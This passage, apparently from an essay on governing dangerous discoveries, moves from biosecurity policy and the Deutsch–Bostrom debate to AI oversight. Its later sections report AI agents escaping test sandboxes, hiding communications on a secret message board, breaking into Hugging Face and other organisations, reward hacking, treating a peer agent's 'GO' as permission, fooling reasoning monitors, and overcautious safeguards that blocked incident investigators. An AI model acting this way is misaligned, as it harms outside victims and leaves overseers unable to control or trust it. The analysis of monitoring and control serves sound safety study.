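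The government has been much more cautious about controlling ideas. The policy suggests that journals consider extra review for risky papers, but doesn't require it. Purely computational research is generally allowed, even if researchers use it to design a new biological agent, but the restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the agent. The ban doesn't cover research at institutions that receive no federal money, and covering them would require new legislation.

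In mid-November 2026 the system was still incomplete. Agencies had until 17 November to tell institutions how to comply. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, includes no such guidance from NIH and describes the flagged projects as still paused. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end once the guidance and the review body are in place. The government had stopped research much faster than it could set up a way to decide which projects should restart.

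### Controls on ordered DNA

Many laboratories order DNA from companies, which can refuse a dangerous order without judging the customer's ideas. Older screening looks for sequences that resemble those of known threats. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from 13 October 2026 companies would have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The guidance on how to do this had not appeared by 2 October.

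Screening by function is meant to catch newly invented dangers, which no list includes. But a company then has to predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do, and its predictions will be least reliable for the most original designs. NIH has since given the laboratories it funds until July 2027 to start buying only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy. Its existing requirements apply in the meantime.

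### Patents that the government keeps secret

The American government can also restrict an invention after someone has described it. Under a 1951 law, the patent office shows certain applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can claim compensation.

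About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to patent office figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists. The office receives hundreds of thousands of applications a year, so secrecy affects a tiny fraction of inventions. Outsiders can't tell how many of these secret inventions are actually dangerous, because they can't read the applications.

Officials sometimes misjudge what needs to be secret. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received a secrecy order covering an encryption device, and the government withdrew the order within months after his university protested. A secrecy order usually takes effect before the public has heard of the invention, unlike a prior restraint on a magazine. But it can't stop someone abroad from inventing the same thing, and it doesn't affect an inventor who never applies for a patent.

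### Deutsch on the speed of knowledge

Deutsch sees discovery as the main source of safety. Patel summarises his view as the claim that creative, optimistic societies will develop protective technology faster than static, totalitarian ones develop destructive technology. Patel asks whether this view is compatible with stopping gain-of-function research, which might cause the epidemic it is meant to prevent.

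Deutsch answered that he wouldn't stop research "just because new knowledge might be discovered". He would treat it as a scheduling problem. Scientists might first study how to make laboratories more secure and regard this as part of the same experiment. When Patel pressed him, he agreed that halting the risky work until laboratories met a certain standard could be reasonable in principle. But he suspected that stopping every laboratory would be unnecessary and that a single standard would not suit them all.

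This is close to what the scientists at Asilomar did, but further from the 2026 policy, under which some experiments should never take place.

Deutsch's argument is convincing when defenders discover something their enemies can't easily use. It is weaker when both sides can use the same discovery, because an enemy can copy a published method without being creative. It also doesn't cover accidents in the open society's own laboratories.

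Scientists may also gain knowledge quickly and still not protect people in time. In January 2020 they designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. Testing and manufacturing took most of the year, and by the time American regulators authorised the first vaccine in December, more than 1.5 million people had died. The vaccines then saved millions of lives, which supports Deutsch's general view of knowledge, but a faster-spreading or deadlier disease could have done far more damage during those eleven months.

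### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that some discovery may be ruinous by default. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless they change how they govern the world. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. The default has three features:

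1. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that need worldwide cooperation.
3. People have many different motives, and at least a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. Physicists could not have known in advance that this was impossible, and nobody could have taken back such a method once it was published. Humanity partly depended on luck, since bombs turned out to need materials that governments could control, though the example doesn't show that any future discovery will be like the one Bostrom imagines.

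Bostrom considers two main remedies, policing strong enough to stop almost any individual and effective global governance. The first might require constant surveillance of everyone. He recognises that such powers could themselves produce a lasting tyranny, and doesn't claim to have shown that people should create them. Deutsch's theory suggests that a society able to suppress every dangerous idea may also suppress the ideas it needs to solve its next problem.

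Deutsch and Bostrom disagree largely about whether defences can keep up with dangerous discoveries. Deutsch thinks each discovery generally leaves people better able to cope with the next. Bostrom's argument holds if there is even one exception, a discovery that is cheap, destructive and harder to defend against than to use.

### Accidents, near misses and dangers found in time

The record of laboratory accidents supports some of Bostrom's concern. These are some of the best documented:

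| Year | Place | What escaped | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Birmingham, England | Smallpox, from a university laboratory | 1 |
| 1979 | Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union | Anthrax, from a military plant | At least 66 |
| 2004 | Beijing, China | SARS, from a research institute | 1 |

The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, so it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident or with infected animals.

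These cases show that good intentions and trained staff don't reliably prevent microbes from escaping. They are less useful for estimating how often escapes happen, because laboratories may not notice or report every accident. NIH (2026) has proposed that institutions report every incident at the two highest containment levels, including possible exposures. More complete reports would let regulators learn from failures that harmed nobody.

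In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released about fifteen million, because they had overlooked the effect of one of its ingredients. The fallout reached islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. The mistake is good evidence that experts can badly underestimate a new technology even after careful calculation.

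The history of ozone depletion supports Deutsch's view. Chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Two chemists predicted the damage in 1974, British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to reduce the chemicals in 1987. Knowledge made it possible to detect the danger and replace the chemicals. But luck also played a part. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that if industry had used similar compounds based on bromine, they would have done much greater damage before anyone knew to look for it.

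Scientists may have identified the danger of mirror organisms before anyone has made one. These would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use, and some biologists fear that natural defences would not recognise them. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson quotes two microbiologists who usually defend gain-of-function research but conclude that nobody should create these organisms. They argue that people have to take even a remote chance of an escape seriously if it could be an existential disaster. The 2026 policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

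Mirror organisms show that people can sometimes describe a dangerous invention well enough to restrict it before it exists. Biologists could warn of the danger because they could reason from what they knew about immunity, but the next danger may depend on something nobody knows yet.

### What survival so far can show

Humanity has survived every discovery it has made, but this is weak evidence that the next one will be safe, because only survivors can look back at the record.

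Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives after fifty marksmen fire at him. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By similar reasoning, our survival might be some evidence that the dangers were small.

The record doesn't establish much, even if we treat it as an ordinary run of successful trials. Civilisation has survived the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, but by the rule of three, this can't exclude a risk of destruction of about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of destruction over the next century would be above 95%.

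Disasters short of extinction provide better evidence because they leave survivors to record them. If some discoveries could kill everyone, we might expect others to have killed a tenth of humanity first, and none has done so suddenly. This is mildly reassuring about dangers that come in many sizes, such as epidemics, but much less so about a self-spreading organism that would either die out immediately or reach the whole world.

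## Whether methods made for people carry over to creative machines

Courts, voters and research funders don't need to foresee people's ideas, because they can limit what one person does and correct mistakes afterwards. Their methods rely on facts about people that may not be true of machines. Each person exists in only one copy, for example, and usually has something to lose.

### AGIs as persons under the law

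Deutsch regards anything that thinks as a person, so he expects the same upbringing, rights and courts to work for AGIs.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that nobody could punish such a machine. He argues that a robot with a backup copy has little reason to fear prison or even dismantling, so it can't make a credible promise. Deutsch replies that a fine would still reduce the machine's access to hardware. He compares an AGI that hides behind a backup to a gangster boss who sends minions to commit crimes and take the blame, and says the law already has ways of dealing with such bosses.

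The reply works if the AGI owns property and wants to keep it. A legislature could let it own property without deciding whether it thinks, since the law already treats companies as persons that can own things, make contracts and pay fines. But a company might then avoid responsibility by registering its most dangerous program as a separate person with almost no assets, much as some large companies leave hazardous work to small ones that can go bankrupt.

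Giving an AGI full rights would cause more trouble. If it could vote and made a million copies of itself, the copies could outvote a city. Hardware costs would limit the number of copies, but those costs may fall, and an AGI willing to break the law could run copies on other people's computers.

### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

Institutions might also help with machines that are not persons. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective engineers give an AI to a contract with gaps. Engineers often train an AI with a reward function, which scores each action the AI might take in each situation. A perfect reward function would match what people want in every case, but engineers can rarely write one, because some situations don't occur to them and others are too expensive or difficult to describe. For example, OpenAI once rewarded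 a program for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game. The program scored highly by circling the same targets and never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. The order doesn't mention that the buyer can refuse rotten peas or that a hurricane excuses the farmer. People use law and custom to fill such gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps in their instructions the same way.

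People sometimes leave gaps in a contract deliberately because they expect to learn more later. They may prefer to renegotiate then, or to leave disputes to a judge who will know more of the facts. Engineers can likewise release a system with a rough objective and revise it later, but the system may do harm in the meantime.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a limit to the comparison between an employee and an AI. An employee has interests of her own, and her employer can use pay to bring them closer to his. An AI has, in principle, only the goal that its designers gave it. But if that goal differs from what they meant, the AI may still work against them, for instance by withholding information that would lead them to change the goal.

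Some researchers have more recently begun designing institutions for groups of AI agents. Großmann cites a 2026 proposal by Truong and colleagues to test whether rules, monitoring, sanctions and repair can stop agents from overusing shared computing power or memory, and help them recover from failures. Other researchers would align AI with principles chosen through a fair process rather than with a fixed set of values. This resembles Popper's decision to stop asking who should rule. Großmann objects that people would then have to define a fair process. That is true, but people in many countries have agreed on how to run elections while disagreeing about who should win.

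AI systems that behave ethically alone may behave less ethically in a group. Großmann reports that Shen and colleagues compared single AI systems with groups of them, all built from models trained to follow the same ethical principles. The groups achieved business goals more effectively but behaved less ethically. Human organisations have this problem too, so the result is a reason to want institutions for machines, though it doesn't show that such institutions would work.

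### Copies, speed and weak sanctions

Jailing a burglar stops him from committing burglaries, at least for a while, but shutting down one copy of a program prevents very little if a thousand others are running. Copying also has an advantage, because reforming one burglar doesn't reform the rest, whereas engineers who find a fault in a program can replace every copy they control. They can't replace copies that someone has stolen or downloaded.

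Copies also tend to share flaws. The two-key rule for nuclear missiles depends on two officers being unlikely to make the same mistake. Two copies of a model had the same training, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other. A model from another company might be a more independent reviewer, but only if that company trained it differently.

Correction after the event works best if little happens before anyone notices. Elections are years apart and trials take months, while a program can take thousands of actions in a weekend. Großmann adds that many institutions rely on the effort that large-scale action used to require. Anyone could send a public authority hundreds of comments or applications, but few people had the time. With AI, sending them takes so little effort that they can overwhelm an office set up to deal with people.

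Sanctions are weak too. Today's AI agents own nothing a court could take, so a company would have to pay any fine. Engineers can change a program's behaviour directly by retraining it, which a court cannot do to a criminal. But training discourages only conduct that somebody notices, and a faulty reward can encourage the wrong conduct.

It is often unclear who is responsible for what an agent does. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI attributed the attack to its models. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools replied, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." A cybersecurity researcher quoted in the same report was more impressed by how little direction the agents had needed. They can both be right, because a company may be responsible for creating a danger even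 if it could not have predicted the form the harm would take.

Großmann argues that those who deploy agents or give them resources should remain identifiable and accountable. Negligence law may still leave victims without compensation when a system does something nobody could have foreseen, unless lawmakers impose strict liability and the company can afford to pay.

### Records, replay and rollback

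Machines also allow some tests and corrections that are impossible with people. Operators can record what a system does, including the reasoning a language model writes before it acts. They can restart the system from a point in the record, change one fact and see whether it behaves differently. They can test the same version thousands of times and return to an earlier version if a fault appears.

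Developers can undo a bad habit a model learned in training by returning to an earlier version, which a school can't do with a child. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example. In February 2026 the company noticed that a model in training was writing notes to a reviewer, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model had also learned to pile up disclaimers because a reward meant to encourage honesty favoured them. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a version that had not learned these habits.

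These methods have limits. Rolling back a system doesn't undo what it has already done to people. Records of a model's reasoning can also be misleading. Großmann cites evidence that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can encourage it to hide what it is doing. Anthropic therefore tries to avoid training on this reasoning, but found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its runs.

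If AGIs are people, most of these methods may also be morally wrong. Deutsch suspects that any testing of an AGI during its creation would be counterproductive and perhaps immoral, as he thinks it is in educating children. A person with full rights could presumably refuse to let anyone read her thoughts or erase her memory of the last three days. Makers who treat a machine as a person give it a reason to respect the law, but they lose the methods of correction that work only on machines.

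### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their usual safeguards and put them in an environment it believed was isolated. Agents running mainly on a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release reached the internet, searched for ways to pass their test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

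OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents found unknown flaws. OpenAI also missed several warnings. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents, although they were not supposed to communicate. Later that month an OpenAI team saw the messages and some forbidden internet use. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the security team rebuilt the service the agents were using as a message board, which deleted their messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

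OpenAI's failure was only partly a failure to foresee new ideas. Its staff had seen the agents break the rules weeks before the attack, but those who handled the problem in July did not realise how important the messages were.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes monitoring software that uses a language model to pick out suspicious events. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI connected the two the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials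 and learned that it already had.

The attack shows how much speed matters. Hugging Face's log contains more than 17,000 events, and Help Net Security says the intrusion lasted about four days, so the agents averaged roughly one event every 20 seconds. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first had safeguards that blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use a model run on its own computers. Safeguards that are too strict can therefore hinder correction.

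Some agents objected to the attack. One called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and declined to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. It treated a peer's message as permission, and a two-key rule fails in the same way when the second officer simply trusts the first.

Training had probably made matters worse. In an earlier task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. The reward depended on the result but not on how the agent obtained it, which is the kind of gap Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. The cybersecurity test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the attack. OpenAI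 now wants to reward agents for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is impossible.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible, and now requires monitors to read the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

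OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity behind a very serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is fast for a human institution, but at the average rate of the July attack, the agents would add nearly 90 events to the log in that time. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because the company and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other. Checking every connection before the tests would have helped reveal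 the mistake.

The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. The complaint is reasonable, since the search began only after a competitor published its own failure. That timing also shows how useful such publications are.

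The first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some that had internet access. In August, while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found more such runs and identified a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. The table shows how long each problem lasted before someone recognised it.

| Problem | Began | Recognised by | Delay |
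|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange forbidden messages | 12 May | OpenAI, after a security alert on 19 July | 68 days |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | At most 5 days |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April (earliest) | Anthropic, searching its records on 23–24 July | About three months |
| A Claude model breaks into other systems | January | Anthropic, collecting records for METR in August | About seven months |

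Both AI companies had records of what their agents were doing, but a record helps with correction only if someone reads and understands it. Hugging Face was quickest because it was watching its own systems for intruders.

Anthropic's investigation also shows the value of replay. In July the company had described the breaches as closer to operational mistakes than to faults in the models, mainly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then restarted the models from points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change this model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

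Another model had stopped by itself when it realised its target was real, which Anthropic had presented as a hopeful sign. In most of the reruns, however, the model carried on with the attack. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and admits it relied too much on what they wrote about their own beliefs. Investigators of a human crime can't do this kind of test, because they can't rerun the crime with one clue changed.

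Repeated testing was less successful. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed such serious misbehaviour, because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In a test of this kind that it has since built, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The improvement may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation.

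Anthropic also tried new monitors on the old records. Those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor built from a language model can make the same mistake as the model it checks. One that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

These breaches also test the idea that machines can fill gaps in their instructions. Anthropic's prompts didn't specify which systems the models could attack, but a human security tester would know not to break into a stranger's company without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so it could apply the rule but did not reliably apply it without them.

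### Pauses, outside evaluators and new rules

Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks and that OpenAI did so for two weeks. A pause prevents further harm while it lasts but doesn't correct the fault, so its value depends on what the company changes in the meantime. Anthropic built a program that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to confirm that their environments are isolated and their tasks solvable, and to state exactly what a model may attack. It then resumed most training but kept some high-risk tasks on hold. These changes do correct faults, but they mostly address the kind of failure that has already happened.

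OpenAI's changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run bypassed the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models use tools.

Outside evaluators can correct a company's account of its own mistakes if they choose what to examine. Fortune (2026) reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings that OpenAI had missed in May and June. Anthropic's agreement with METR is better in this respect because it gives METR access to records from outside the period of the breaches and lets employees share confidential information with it. The initial agreement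 lasts eight weeks.

In September Anthropic also committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this. The commitment will be most useful if the evaluators can publish findings that the company dislikes. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. For now, the accord is only a voluntary promise to correct errors, and no court can enforce it.

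Illinois's audit law for AI developers gives outside checks a legal basis. But an audit corrects only the errors that auditors know how to look for, as Anthropic's own checks before release showed.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let it force changes that a company refuses to make. But the rules largely exempt research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI didn't intend to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the Commission could have intervened before the break-in.
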